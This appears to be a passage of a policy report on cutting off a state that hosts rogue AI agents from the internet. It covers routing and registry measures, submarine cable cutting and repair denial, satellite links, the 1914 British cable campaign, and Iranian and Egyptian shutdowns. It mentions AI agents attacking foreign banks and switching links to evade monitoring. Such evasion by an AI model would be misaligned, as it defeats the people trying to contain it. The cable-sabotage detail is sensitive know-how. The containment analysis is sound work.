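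The EU had also not sanctioned Stark's other main link to the internet, the Dutch provider MIRhosting. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), MIRhosting became the only provider connecting WorkTitans to the wider internet. On May 18, 2026, almost a year after the sanctions, Dutch investigators arrested the two companies' co-owners on suspicion of breaking sanctions law and seized more than 800 servers. One of the co-owners denies the transfer was meant to evade sanctions and says it happened before the sanctions appeared.

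Even that did not take the network offline. ELLIO, a security company that records scanning and attacks on its own sensors, checked the routing tables eight days after the raid. Stark's old AS no longer announced anything, and about a third of the address ranges that ELLIO had seen the successor use in the previous 90 days had disappeared from the tables. The successor was still announcing 484 blocks and scanning. By then, MIRhosting had said it had paused its service to WorkTitans. If so, another network was probably carrying the routes.

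Aeza, a Russian hosting firm, did much the same. The United States sanctioned it in July 2025, and on July 20 Silent Push, another security company, saw Aeza's address ranges begin moving to an AS run by a British company called Hypercore. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore in November, four months after the move, according to a notice from the law firm Willkie (2025). A private company did this with some paperwork and a few new registrations, so a coalition that filtered a whole state would have to update its lists within hours.

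### Registries revoke records and certificates

The regional registries keep the records that allowed Stark to transfer its addresses from one company to the next. Recorded Future says Stark survived partly because RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, did not intervene meaningfully. RIPE NCC is based in the Netherlands, so it is subject to Dutch courts and EU law. A coalition could ask it to delete a haven state's records, much as Ukraine asked in 2022 for Russia to be removed from the internet.

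Deleting an entry from the address database would change little by itself, because routers don't consult the database when they forward packets. Some providers build their filters from it and would stop accepting the deleted prefixes, but others would still accept them. If the registry also gave the addresses to someone else, two networks would announce the same prefix, and traffic would reach one or the other depending on where in the world it came from.

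Certificates affect routing more directly. The holder of a prefix can publish a signed record stating which AS may announce it. Networks that check these records classify each route as valid, invalid (the record names a different AS), or unknown (no record exists). They discard invalid routes but normally accept unknown ones, because many ordinary networks have never published a record. If a registry only revoked the haven state's certificates, its routes would go from valid to unknown, and most networks would keep using them. To get them discarded, the registry would have to publish a new record naming AS 0, a number reserved to mean that nobody may announce the prefix. Networks that check would then drop the routes within hours, without anyone having to persuade them individually, though Dune could stop checking.

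Vermeer also describes a more aggressive use of the same system, in which someone who controls a registry's keys forges announcements to draw traffic into networks they choose. A coalition could in theory use this to divert the haven state's incoming traffic from Dune and discard it. That would be an attack on networks that had declined to cooperate, and it would give every operator in the world reason to stop trusting the registry's certificates.

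For a global shutdown, Vermeer thinks the domain name system might be an easier target than routing, since the few root server operators based outside the United States are all in allied countries. Against a single country, the obvious step is to delete its ending, such as .ru for Russia, from the root. Once stored copies of the deleted record expired, people everywhere would have trouble finding websites under that ending. An agent inside the country could still find a foreign bank it wanted to attack, because the deletion would not affect names under .com.

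## Could cables be cut and satellite links blocked?

The haven state's carrier can get around filters and cancelled contracts only while some physical link crosses the border. A coalition could try to close those links, as Britain did when it cut Germany's telegraph cables in 1914. Recent evidence on the effects comes mostly from accidents and suspected sabotage.

### Cutting a submarine cable

If the far end of a submarine cable is in a coalition country, that country's government can order the operator to switch off the station where the cable comes ashore. The shutdown takes minutes, and the operator can reverse it. Cutting the cable at sea makes sense only if the coalition controls neither end, for instance when the cable runs from the haven state to a neighbor that is friendly to that state.

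Cutting a submarine cable is easy. Cables normally lie uncovered on the seabed in water deeper than 100 meters, according to *Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era* (Frazier, 2026). *You've Read About Submarine Cable Breaks. Now Read About the Repairs* (Mauldin, 2025) reports that operators repair about 200 faults a year and that fishing vessels and dragged anchors cause two-thirds of all faults. Repair crews also cut cables on purpose. When the *South China Morning Post* described a Chinese device that could sever deep-sea cables, Kentik's *Subsea Cables Parted in Red Sea Again* (2025) identified it as a grapnel that the repair industry had used for decades.

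Cutting only the haven state's cable is harder. A dragged anchor can damage several cables at once, as when one ship damaged six in 2008. Long cables also tend to serve many countries through branches, so cutting the shared trunk would disconnect other countries too. To avoid that, the coalition would have to cut the haven state's own branch, probably in or near its waters.

The operator on shore can locate a break by sending a pulse of light down the fiber and timing the reflection. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a round trip of 0.37 milliseconds means the break is 37 kilometers away. Engineers found the break in Tonga's cable at that distance in January 2022.

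Repairing a cut cable requires a ship. Orange Marine, which operates six repair ships, normally promises to sail within 24 hours, but its chief executive told The National (2025) that loading spare cable can take up to a day. Reaching the site can take another ten days. APNIC's *When volcanoes go bang, submarine cables do … what?* (2022) describes a repair in water about 2,000 meters deep. If the cable is still in one piece, a remotely operated vehicle or a cutter towed by the ship severs it at the damaged point. The ship moves about two kilometers to one side, hooks the end on that side, lifts it and ties it to a buoy. It then lifts the other end, splices on new cable, lays this back to the buoy and joins the two.

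Frazier gives an average repair time of 78 days in 2022 and 32 days in 2025. *ITU's submarine cable resilience report puts numbers on a problem* (Sofia Connect, 2026), by the chief executive of a Bulgarian carrier, instead cites the average time before a repair begins, which rose from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 in 2024. The figures are hard to reconcile, but both imply that a cut cable is usually out of service for weeks.

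A coalition isolating a country could prolong cable repairs. Few companies own repair ships, and the coalition could forbid those under its jurisdiction to take the job. A repair ship also has to stay still while it works, so warships could easily drive it off. If the repair succeeded, the coalition could cut the cable again in a fraction of the time the repair took. A haven state would have to own a repair ship or borrow one from a friendly power, and the ship would need an escort.

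### What happened when cables broke

Tonga's only international cable failed on January 15, 2022, the day an undersea volcano erupted. The government had agreed on a satellite backup with the operator Kacific after an outage in 2019, but a dispute over money stopped the deal, according to *Loss of Tonga's telecommunication* (Schia, Gjesvik and Rødningen, 2022). The country was offline except for a few satellite phones and diplomatic missions' own equipment. Kacific and other operators then brought in what capacity they could, but it never met more than 12.5% of the national need.

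The repair ship sailed from Papua New Guinea and picked up spare cable in Samoa, some of it borrowed from other cable systems in the region. It arrived on February 2, and the crew found that seabed currents after the eruption had dragged one piece of cable five kilometers. They replaced 92 of the cable's 827 kilometers. Cloudflare's *Internet is back in Tonga after 38 days of outage* (2022) shows traffic returning to normal on February 22.

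Taiwan's Matsu islands, which lie less than 20 kilometers from the Chinese coast, have two cables to Taiwan's main island. A Chinese fishing boat damaged one on February 2, 2023, and hardly anyone noticed. Six days later, a Chinese cargo ship's anchor broke the other. The 13,000 residents normally used 8 to 9 gigabits per second, but the backup, a microwave radio link across 200 kilometers of sea, could carry only 2.2 gigabits per second. The operator gave priority to government offices, the military and hospitals. A resident wrote in The Diplomat's *After Chinese Vessels Cut Matsu Internet Cables, Taiwan Shows Its Communications Resilience* (2023) that a text message took 15 to 20 minutes to send. In March, engineers raised the link's capacity to 3.8 gigabits per second, and a text took about a minute. A ship repaired one of the cables on March 31, after the islands had spent 50 days without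 either.

Both cables failed again in early 2025, this time probably from age. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports in *Taiwan-Matsu Subsea Cable No.2 Completely Broken* that the microwave link could by then carry 12.6 gigabits per second, more than the islands' peak demand of 9.5. The ministry says phone and internet services kept working normally. Two years of preparation had prevented another 50-day crisis. A government that expected isolation could prepare in the same way if it had a willing neighbor within radio range. Even Cuba is within 200 kilometers of Haiti, Jamaica and the Bahamas.

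In February 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen struck the cargo ship *Rubymar*, which dragged its anchor and damaged three of the more than a dozen cables in the Red Sea. HGC, a Hong Kong carrier, estimated that this affected 25% of traffic. Reuters, in Dawn (2024), applies that figure to traffic under the Red Sea, while Gulf News' *Red Sea cable chaos* applies it to all traffic between Asia and Europe. No country went offline, though Fortune (2024) reports noticeably worse service in India, Pakistan and parts of East Africa.

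The repairs took up to six months because the Houthis were still attacking ships and permits were contested. TechCentral reports that Yemen's internationally recognized government approved work on two cables but refused it for the third, AAE-1, over a dispute with one of its owners. *Damaged Subsea Cables Repaired in Red Sea* (Solon and Hatem, 2024) reports that AAE-1 nevertheless returned to service first, in July.

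In September 2025, four Red Sea cables failed, probably because of another anchor. Kentik found that the two main operators in the United Arab Emirates each lost two foreign transit providers, but others took over. It also found that at least one network of YemenNet, the provider in Houthi-held Yemen, lost two providers and switched to satellite. Bhatia (2025), in *Submarine cable cuts at Jeddah impact connectivity in the Indian subcontinent*, traced traffic from Europe to India that crossed the United States and the Pacific instead. Kentik calls the overall effect on traffic levels "subtle".

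| Case | Capacity lost | What replaced it | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonga, 2022 | All of it | Satellites, at most 12.5% of need | 38 days |
| Matsu, 2023 | About three-quarters | Microwave link | 50 days for the first cable |
| Red Sea, 2024 | About 25% (HGC's estimate) | Other cables | Up to six months |
| Red Sea, 2025 | Some providers in several countries | Other cables, and satellite in part of Yemen | Five months for three cables, and the fourth was still out in March 2026 |

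*Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026) gives the repair times for 2025. In these cases, the number of remaining routes mattered far more than the speed of repair. Most users affected by the Red Sea outage lost only some speed, although those cables were out for much longer than Tonga's.

The remaining capacity matters more for isolation than the share lost. Matsu's remaining 2.2 gigabits per second made ordinary life miserable for 13,000 people, but a single user with all of it could have sent a terabyte in about an hour.

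### Does worldwide redundancy protect a single country?

Vermeer argues that nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet, partly because it has so many connections. The world has well over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 submarine cables in service or planned. Vermeer estimates that disconnecting them would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly every government would have to agree.

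Despite these numbers, an individual country can be vulnerable. Tonga had only one cable, and Matsu had two. The coalition doesn't need to close exchange points inside the haven state, since those mostly connect local networks to each other. It needs cooperation only from governments at the other ends of the links, although a single refusal can keep the country online.

Vermeer also cites private connections that public data miss, but these hinder cable cutting less than they hinder routing measures. Once the cable to a building abroad is cut, the haven state cannot use a private connection between two networks in that building. Cutting cables can therefore close links that the coalition has never identified, provided it finds every cable.

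Vermeer's other two objections, land lines and satellites, apply to a single country as much as to the world.

### Land borders

For many countries, land links through neighboring countries matter more than submarine cables. Turkmenistan is landlocked, so the submarine cables that carry its traffic come ashore in other countries. Cutting them would disconnect those countries too, and Turkmenistan's traffic could still take another land route.

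Coastal countries often have land cables too. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar all have land connections to Saudi Arabia, and Kuwait also has one to Iraq. Mauldin warns that these might not have enough capacity if the Gulf's submarine cables failed, but they would keep the countries online. Because of long-standing problems with Iran, cable companies laid all the cables through the Strait of Hormuz in Omani waters. Cutting them to isolate Iran would harm Gulf states that had no part in the dispute, and Iran could still use fiber across its land borders.

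Land lines are also easier to fix. A crew can drive to the break and usually splice the fiber within a day or so, without a ship or a spare cable from another country. To keep a land line closed, the coalition would need the neighbor to switch off its side, or would have to attack the line repeatedly on someone's territory. International law treats these options very differently, as a later section explains.

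### Satellites

Iran has tried for years to stop satellite internet from the ground. After the protests of 2022, the American company SpaceX's Starlink service began accepting connections from Iran. Madory (2026), in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, explains that an operator normally needs a telecom license from the local government and its permission to use radio frequencies. Starlink had neither, but activists smuggled in terminals, the dishes that connect users to the satellites, and Starlink kept serving them despite Iran's complaints to the International Telecommunication Union. Iran passed a law that equates using Starlink with espionage, which is punishable by death.

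*When Iran took the Internet hostage, Elon Musk held the keys* (The Space Review, 2026) reports that people with satellite terminals still sent pictures and videos to foreign media during Iran's January 2026 shutdown. The government seized equipment and jammed the signal, and Madory reports a new form of jamming in some urban areas. But the terminals served only a small minority, and he doubts that any such tool could restore service to 90 million people.

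Iran had police on the ground but no power over Starlink, whereas a coalition that included the United States could order Starlink to refuse every terminal in the haven state but would have no police there. The order would probably work well against Starlink itself. A satellite has to aim its signal at the area where the terminal is, so the operator knows roughly where its users are. The coalition would still have to deal with terminals just across the border, which a neighbor friendly to the haven state could connect to it by fiber. It would also have to decide what to do about customers who had nothing to do with the agents, since a refusal would disconnect many of them in a country that relies on Starlink as heavily as Niger does.

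Jamming would be harder for the coalition than for Iran, which can put transmitters in the cities where the terminals are. The coalition would have to jam from aircraft, ships or a neighbor's territory, and would probably disrupt users in other countries.

The haven state could also turn to other operators. Kacific, Intelsat and several others supplied Tonga, and at least part of YemenNet switched to the satellite company BusinessCom as soon as its cables failed. Many of these services use satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, which adds roughly half a second to each exchange of messages. This delay hardly matters to an agent logging in to a bank. The coalition would have to persuade every operator whose satellites cover the country to refuse service, and some of those operators belong to governments that might side with the haven state. China, for example, is launching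 two large low-orbit networks, Guowang and Qianfan.

The capacity such operators could supply depends on how many satellites cover the country and how many terminals it can import. In Tonga, several companies together met an eighth of the demand of about 110,000 people. The same capacity would meet almost none of the demand in a country of 90 million, but a haven state that reserved it for a few data centers could keep the agents online.

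## What did Britain gain by cutting Germany's telegraph cables in 1914?

On August 5, 1914, the day after it declared war on Germany, Britain cut the undersea telegraph cables that ran from Germany through the English Channel. Only a few radio stations could then reach across an ocean, so nearly all urgent messages between continents went by cable. Tonga and Matsu got their connections back when a repair ship arrived, but Germany could not get one past the British navy, so its government spent the rest of the war looking for other ways to send messages.

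### Why Britain could do it

British firms owned 56.2% of the world's submarine cable network in 1908, compared with 19.5% for American firms and 9.4% for French ones, according to Headrick's *Radio Versus Cable*, which draws on his book *The Invisible Weapon*. The places where cables came ashore gave Britain even more control. In 1911, the American company Western Union leased the last two British-owned transatlantic cables, which worried some members of Parliament. But the Postmaster-General told them that all 13 cables from the United Kingdom to North America landed in Canada or Newfoundland, as recorded in Hansard's *Atlantic Cable*. Officials of the British Empire could therefore read or stop telegrams at both ends of these cables, whoever owned them.

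Britain first used this power in the Boer War of 1899–1902, when it censored news from South Africa. *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (2019) traces Germany's investment in colonial radio stations to the fear this censorship caused. Germany also laid its own cables, but Headrick calls the effort hopeless because cables were expensive and British ships could cut them in a war.

A sub-committee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for war, signed its report *Submarine cable communications in time of war* on December 11, 1911. According to the Naval Submarine League's *German Special Submarine Operations During WW I*, the Post Office agreed with the navy to cut five German cables in the Channel. Eastern Telegraph, the leading British cable company, agreed to store spare cable and keep repair ships at points around the empire.

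British planners had much less to fear from an attack on their own cables. According to Oxford's Museum of the History of Science, an enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and five to isolate South Africa. Even so, the planners wanted a backup radio link to Norway. The Committee of Imperial Defence's *Telegraph Communications in Time of War* warned that a neutral Sweden could lawfully refuse to carry messages for either side, as the Dutch East Indies had done during the Russo-Japanese War.

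Accounts differ on whether Britain meant from the start to read German messages as well as stop them. *Zimmerman Telegram* (Cox, 2016), a US Navy history, says the plan was meant to force Germany onto radio and other channels. The BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One* says Britain mainly wanted to silence Germany and noticed the intelligence benefits later. The BBC's version fits better with the orders given to the censors Britain posted at cable stations across the empire just before the cut, whose stated task was to keep intelligence from the enemy and stop Germany writing to its agents.

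### What Britain cut, and how long it took

A coded telegram reached Superintendent Bourdeaux in Dover just after midnight on August 5. By 1:52 a.m. he was at sea on the cable ship *Alert*, and most of the crew didn't know what the mission was. At 3:15 the ship began dragging a hook along the seabed. Within a few hours, the crew had raised and cut five cables, including two that ran to New York by way of the Azores.

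The BBC's account names the *Alert* as the ship that cut the cables, as do later scholars. It draws on Bourdeaux's own report, which is much better evidence than the accounts that name other ships. Some accounts, including one published by the US Department of Defense, name the *Telconia*. Barbara Tuchman's book on the Zimmermann telegram does too, but it relies on what a retired naval officer remembered decades later. The Encyclopedia Britannica's *Submarine Cable Telegraphy*, written in the early 1920s, credits a cruiser.

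The BBC writes that Britain cut off almost all of Germany's communications with the outside world in these few hours, but took 13 months to cut off the rest. In the following weeks, Britain cut six more cables, which connected it to Germany. On August 12, a British warship shelled the station on Yap, a Pacific island that linked Germany to Shanghai, the Dutch East Indies and Guam.

The remaining links ran through neutral countries. Fairclough (2020), in *The Ethical Challenge of Information Warfare*, writes that Liberia and the United States acted against German facilities on their soil under British diplomatic pressure. Spain, Portugal and Brazil did not, so Britain cut the German cables in their territory between November 1914 and September 1915. Britain had the world's strongest navy and a plan made three years earlier, but it could not finish cutting Germany's cables without violating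 the sovereignty of neutral countries.

### What Germany used instead

Germany's best replacement for the cables was a radio station at Nauen, near Berlin. The historian Heidi Tworek writes in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online that in 1914 it was the only station in Europe that could reach North America. Nauen sent news at least twice a day to a German-built station at Sayville, on the US east coast, and in October 1916 this news reached about 2,000 American newspapers. The US Navy supervised Sayville to enforce American neutrality.

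Radio was good for spreading news, but anyone with a receiver could listen, so Germany relied on codes to keep its messages secret. Britain had a copy of the German navy's codebook, and a naval intelligence section called Room 40 started with it and learned to read German messages.

Couriers had to pass the British blockade. In September 1915, acting on a message Room 40 had intercepted, British soldiers boarded a ship near Falmouth and searched an American journalist's briefcase. They found sabotage reports from German attachés in the United States, according to Prologue, the magazine of the US National Archives. Britain leaked the papers to the American press.

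Sweden helped Germany by sending German telegrams as part of its own diplomatic traffic, and Britain read some of these too. In September 1917, the US State Department published three telegrams from Germany's envoy in Buenos Aires to Berlin. According to papers released by the US National Security Agency, Britain had supplied them, and they became notorious as the "sink without trace" messages.

In 1916, Germany also began building a worldwide radio network centered on Nauen, with new stations planned in Argentina, China and Mexico. Britain worked to stop each station separately. It applied diplomatic pressure in China with Japan's help. Argentina had its station dismantled only after Britain released intercepted messages from the German envoy there. Mexico resisted diplomacy, so a Royal Navy captain secretly destroyed the vacuum tubes that the station in Mexico City needed to amplify Nauen's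 signal.

### The Zimmermann telegram

In January 1917, Germany was preparing to let its submarines sink any ship supplying Britain, and expected this might bring the United States into the war. Arthur Zimmermann, the foreign minister, decided to offer Mexico an alliance if that happened. Mexico would receive Texas, New Mexico and Arizona after a German victory. He considered sending the offer by submarine, but it would have arrived too late.

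He used American diplomatic cables instead. On January 16, his office gave the coded text to the American ambassador in Berlin, who sent it on without knowing what it said. The message went through Copenhagen and London to the German embassy in Washington. Britain had left this route open in a May 1915 note to Denmark, which exempted messages of the State Department and American embassies from its restrictions, according to *Searching for Zimmermann*, from the Danish museum Enigma. But British intelligence had been tapping the State Department's cables since early in the war, according to *The Secret History of the Zimmermann Telegram*.

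Room 40's first decode of the Zimmermann telegram was incomplete. The version in *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017), from the British government's historians, includes the start date of the submarine campaign and the proposal for an alliance, but not the promise of territory. Britain later gave the full text to the American ambassador in London.

Britain could not explain how it got the telegram without admitting that it read American diplomatic cables. The US embassy in London therefore advised Washington to find the copy that the German ambassador had forwarded to Mexico through a commercial telegraph office. The US government obtained that copy from Western Union and sent it to London, where an embassy official deciphered it with keys from Room 40. The Department of Defense's *The Zimmermann Telegram* explains that President Wilson could then truthfully say that his own people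 had obtained and deciphered it.

American newspapers printed the telegram in March, and the United States declared war on April 6. The Western Front Association's *The Zimmermann Telegram* (2013), a review of Thomas Boghardt's book, says the telegram triggered American entry but did not cause it. Fairclough considers the sinking of American merchant ships the main reason the United States entered the war.

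The cut led fairly directly to the interception. With a working cable from Emden to New York, Zimmermann would not have needed the Americans or a route through London. People at the time commonly believed that nobody could tap a cable on the seabed, although AT&T showed in 1918 that it was possible. The telegram still reached the German envoy in Mexico City by January 19, three days after it left Berlin. Britain gained because it could read the message and show it to someone who would act on it.

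Fairclough claims the cut did much more, keeping Germany from winning allies, using international banks and commanding forces overseas. Some of this is plausible, particularly for the German colonies, which lost their radio stations as well. But the naval blockade was stopping Germany's trade at the same time, and he doesn't separate the effects of the two.

### Germany's attacks on Allied cables

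German warships landed parties at two island telegraph stations early in the war. On Fanning Island, in the central Pacific, they cut the cable between Canada and Australia. On the Cocos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, the staff had asked for military protection and received none. They sent an alarm before a party from the cruiser *Emden* cut the cables, and the alarm led to the ship's destruction. The Germans also cut a length of spare cable that the staff had laid as a decoy. According to the Encyclopedia Britannica, neither interruption was long or serious.

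Germany did better against Russia, which had few cables. Attacks in the Baltic and Black Seas left Russia without a direct cable to Britain or France. In 1915, a British ship laid a new cable from Scotland to Russia's Arctic coast, working through the polar night.

From 1915, German submarines also dragged grapnels along the seabed to catch cables. By February 1917, seven of the 17 cables between Europe and North America were out of service and three were faulty, according to a British Post Office study described in War on the Rocks' *Trans-Atlantic Bandwidth*. The two German cables were presumably among the seven. Submarines worsened the shortage over the next year and a half, and cut two cables off New York in May 1918, but they never cut enough at once to isolate anyone. Winkler's *Nexus* (2008), a history of American communications in the war, suggests that sinking the few British cable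 ships might have achieved more. The British Admiralty had anticipated this and gave the ships escorts.

### Neutral countries and the peace settlement

Cutting the cables also hurt neutral countries. In 1913, the two cables between Germany and the United States carried 826,000 messages. After the cut, American companies depended on lines that Britain could censor and that government traffic often filled, so a telegram could take days or weeks. Britain also banned most of the private codes that companies used to shorten their messages. One firm that had been sending about 40 cablegrams a week for £40 would have had to pay about £320 to send the same messages in plain English.

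Britain and France then took the two American cables. In 1917, Britain diverted one to Halifax in Canada, and France took the other to Brest. The Allies captured about 20,000 nautical miles of German cable in all. The Treaty of Versailles also restricted German radio, banning political news from Nauen and two other stations for three months. The German Foreign Office got around the ban by using a station the treaty hadn't mentioned.

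Britain, France, Italy and Japan had agreed to divide the captured cables among themselves. The Americans objected at a conference in Washington in 1920 and 1921, pointing out that Britain and France had completed the diversions after the United States joined the war on their side. One proposal was for the five Allies to own the cables jointly. The worst dispute was over Yap, an island that Japan now governed under a League of Nations mandate. Holding it gave Japan control of a cable route between American-held Guam and China. Japan and the United States settled the dispute in December 1921 on terms that protected American access.

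The United States also set out to stop depending on British cables. General Electric and the US Navy founded the Radio Corporation of America, which by 1923 carried 30% of the traffic across the North Atlantic. American long-distance radio stations then had nearly five times the power of the British Empire's. The US government also used warships to keep a cable from landing at Miami, because it would have connected to a British company's network. In March 1921, one of the warships fired on the cable ship. Headrick writes that Britain had lost its dominance of world communications by 1923. He attributes this partly to Britain's poor finances and America's abundant capital, so the anger over wartime cable control was only one cause.

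### How far does the comparison hold?

Britain wanted to slow German communications and eventually read them, which did not require cutting them off completely. A coalition could similarly close most of a haven state's links and leave open one that it could monitor. It would probably learn less than Britain did, because modern encryption would hide the content of most traffic. But the addresses on the packets would still show which foreign bank a server was contacting, and the coalition could warn the bank. However, the AI agents might notice the monitoring and switch to another link, such as a friendly embassy's satellite dish.

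The 1914 cable cutting is a less encouraging precedent if the aim is to keep agents from reaching anyone abroad. After more than two years of British efforts to close every route, a telegram still got from Berlin to Mexico City in three days. An agent with one working route could make thousands of attempts to reach someone abroad in that time.

Britain also had advantages that no state has now. One government controlled the cable ships and most of the important landing sites, and its censors worked in telegraph offices across a worldwide empire. A coalition today would have to persuade dozens of companies under several governments to cooperate, and the world has far more cables than in 1914.

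Most importantly, Britain was at war. It shelled Yap, sabotaged a station in Mexico and cut cables in the territory of neutral countries that had refused to help. According to the BBC, a state would probably cut another's cables today only if war broke out, as in 1914. A coalition that wanted to avoid war would have to stop at diplomatic pressure, which failed when Britain tried it on Spain, Portugal and Brazil.

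## What have national shutdowns and Russia's isolation tests shown?

Governments can cut off their own countries by giving orders to the carriers they license, without a navy or the consent of neutral states. Egypt told its providers to withdraw their routes in 2011. Iran has since learned to block traffic while leaving its routes in place, and Russia has installed equipment that could do the same. North Korea is the closest precedent for isolating a country from outside, because attackers abroad caused at least some of its outages.

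### Egypt withdraws its routes

Just after midnight on January 28, 2011, three days into mass protests, Egypt's main internet providers began withdrawing about 3,500 prefixes from the global routing tables on government orders. They did so one after another over about 15 minutes, which suggests that officials contacted them in turn.

The providers that had originated the routes withdrew them, so foreign networks had no other path to the Egyptian addresses. Submarine cables that crossed Egypt between Europe and Asia kept working because the withdrawn routes led only to those addresses.

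One provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online until January 31. The others announced their prefixes again on February 2, after five days.

Withdrawing routes is quick, but it cuts off both a protester and a ministry if they use the same provider. Madory contrasts Egypt, which became completely unreachable, with Iran, which now keeps its routes up so that it can give chosen users full access.

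### Iran prepares a domestic network

In 2012, Iran was starting to build its National Information Network (NIN), a domestic network officially meant to keep the country running if someone cut it off from the outside world. Madory and the researcher Collin Anderson mapped it that year from servers inside Iran and found that Iranian networks were exchanging routes to addresses beginning with 10. Organizations use these addresses for internal machines, and the public internet has no routes to them. A bank could therefore put a server at such an address, and customers of any participating Iranian provider could reach it, but nobody abroad could.

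The government first relied on this network during a nationwide shutdown in November 2019, after a rise in gasoline prices set off protests. Some networks withdrew their routes, and others kept them but blocked traffic. The domestic network mostly kept working, and a little foreign access remained. Aceto and colleagues say the shutdown lasted about six days, while Madory, who reported on it at the time, says almost two weeks.

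During the protests of September 2022, Iran's government shut down only mobile networks, and only at night. Fixed lines stayed on, and their traffic rose during these curfews, according to Filterwatch, a digital-rights project that monitors Iranian censorship. The curfews totaled roughly 100 hours over two weeks. They made it harder to organize street protests and cost businesses much less than a full shutdown would have.

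In June 2025, during a 12-day war with Israel, Iran cut off most foreign traffic without withdrawing any routes. The government said it was defending the country against cyberattacks and drone strikes. Filters at the national gateway gave false answers to DNS lookups, passed only approved protocols, and used deep packet inspection, which examines packets' contents as well as their addresses. Aceto and colleagues report that international traffic fell by about 90% and that the disruption lasted about two weeks. Filterwatch reports a peak drop of 97% and a duration of 60.5 hours, which probably covers only the most severe part.

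### The cut of January 2026

Protests began again on December 28, 2025. For the first eleven days, authorities disrupted connections in particular districts, such as the area around Tehran's Grand Bazaar. Phones often appeared connected, but apps would not load.

The national cut began on January 8 with IPv6, the newer type of internet address. By 11:50 UTC, the state carrier TIC had withdrawn 98.5% of Iran's IPv6 address space. Few Iranians would have noticed, because IPv6 carried less than 1% of the traffic volume visible to Kentik, although it accounted for about 12% of the requests from human users that Cloudflare recorded. Filterwatch's guess, a plausible one, is that the authorities wanted to push everyone onto IPv4, which their inspection equipment handles better. Cloudflare (2026) found that the IPv6 routes were still missing in late May, long after the January cut had ended, so their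 removal was probably not just a step in the shutdown.

Traffic over IPv4 began to fall at 16:30 UTC and had almost stopped by 18:45. The IPv4 routes stayed up while filters blocked the traffic. For the first week or so, the government went further than it had in any earlier cut. Filterwatch reports that it also shut down the domestic network, text messages, mobile calls, landlines, and even the special SIM cards that normally give officials unrestricted access. But some domestic connections must have survived or returned early, because Filterwatch also describes a messaging app that ran on Iranian infrastructure and served hundreds of thousands of people during the blackout.

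The government restored services in stages. Text messages came back on January 15 and 16, followed by domestic platforms such as the ride-hailing app Snapp on January 17. Google Search returned by January 18, but most of the foreign internet remained blocked. Cloudflare recorded brief recoveries on January 21 and 25, and a lasting one from January 27.

Sources disagree on how long the cut lasted because access returned in stages. Aceto and colleagues count ten days, ending at the first signs of recovery on January 18. VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* (2026) gives 20 days, which fits the recovery on January 27. The longer figure better describes most people's experience, since they could use little of the foreign internet beyond Google Search until January 27. On February 12, traffic was still at 58.9% of its earlier level, according to Filterwatch.

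### Eighty-eight days from February 28

American and Israeli strikes on Iran began on February 28, 2026. Within hours, at about 07:00 UTC, Iran's internet traffic dropped sharply, and Cloudflare saw it fall to well under 1% of previous levels. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) describes a two-stage cut that day and attributes it to deliberate policy. Disruptions at several providers after March 1 may instead have come from war damage to shared infrastructure.

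Accounts of the method differ. Cloudflare found that Iran's IPv4 announcements stayed fairly stable throughout, which points to filtering. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) says that the government restored service by reopening international gateways and modifying routing tables, which implies that it had changed some routes during the cut. Both accounts could be true if, as in January, TIC dropped some of its foreign connections while the remaining ones still announced nearly all of Iran's IPv4 addresses. But Cloudflare's measurements make it unlikely that Iran stopped the traffic with a mass withdrawal of routes like Egypt's.

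This time, the domestic network kept running. The National (2026) reports that banking and delivery services continued, and Dawn's *Internet partially restored in Iran after months-long shutdown* (2026) reports the same for shopping, ride-hailing and education.

Traffic started to return at around 12:00 UTC on May 26. Fixed lines came back first, and mobile networks followed about four hours later. Traffic that day peaked at 40% of the highest level Cloudflare had recorded in 2026. By May 28, it had reached about 60% of its level before January 8, according to Kentik data cited by Filterwatch. It later rose as high as 90%. Cloudflare's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026) reports that it then settled at roughly 59% of the level before the shutdown, similar to what Cloudflare saw in February.

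NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet outages, counted 2,093 hours of near-total isolation in Iran and called it the longest nationwide shutdown in modern history. Kentik, writing on day 48, said the longest was Libya's, which lasted nearly six months in 2011. Iran had 15 times as many people as Libya had then, so its shutdown probably affected the most people.

| Iranian cut | Main method | What still worked | Length |
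|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Withdrawn routes on some networks, blocked traffic on others | Domestic network | 6 days to almost two weeks |
| September 2022 | Mobile networks off at night | Fixed lines | About 100 hours over two weeks |
| June 2025 | Filtering at the gateway | Domestic network and some foreign access | 60.5 hours to two weeks |
| January 2026 | Filtering at the gateway | Very little at first, then domestic services | 10 to 20 days |
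| February–May 2026 | Filtering at the gateway | Domestic network, and foreign access for approved users | 88 days |

It is unclear whether the long cut protected Iran from cyberattacks, which was one of the government's reasons for such measures. In May, the communications minister said that about 500 communications sites had come under attack during the war, but that the attacks had not caused serious disruption. Filterwatch takes this to mean that cyberattacks continued despite the cut. But "sites" could include buildings and masts hit by missiles, so the remark is weak evidence that cyberattacks continued.

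### Allowlisting in practice

An allowlist blocks every connection the state has not approved, whereas ordinary censorship blocks only the websites on a list. Iran used allowlists in two ways.

The first is by service. In January, the government opened Google Search to the general public while the rest of the foreign web stayed closed. By the end of the month, the approved services included Gmail, app stores, ChatGPT, GitHub and Google Maps. Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X remained blocked, though some people reached them with circumvention tools.

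The second kind of exemption is by user. Officials, state media and others the government favors have "white SIM cards" that bypass the filters. Mohammad Marandi, a professor and government adviser, gave high-quality video interviews to foreign broadcasters at the height of the January blackout. Merchants could apply for access through the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, which required them to prove their identity in person, register a fixed internet address and sign a pledge not to misuse the connection. During the war, the state also sold access under the name "Pro Internet" to people who had gone through formal identity checks. The special SIM card cost over 2 million tomans.

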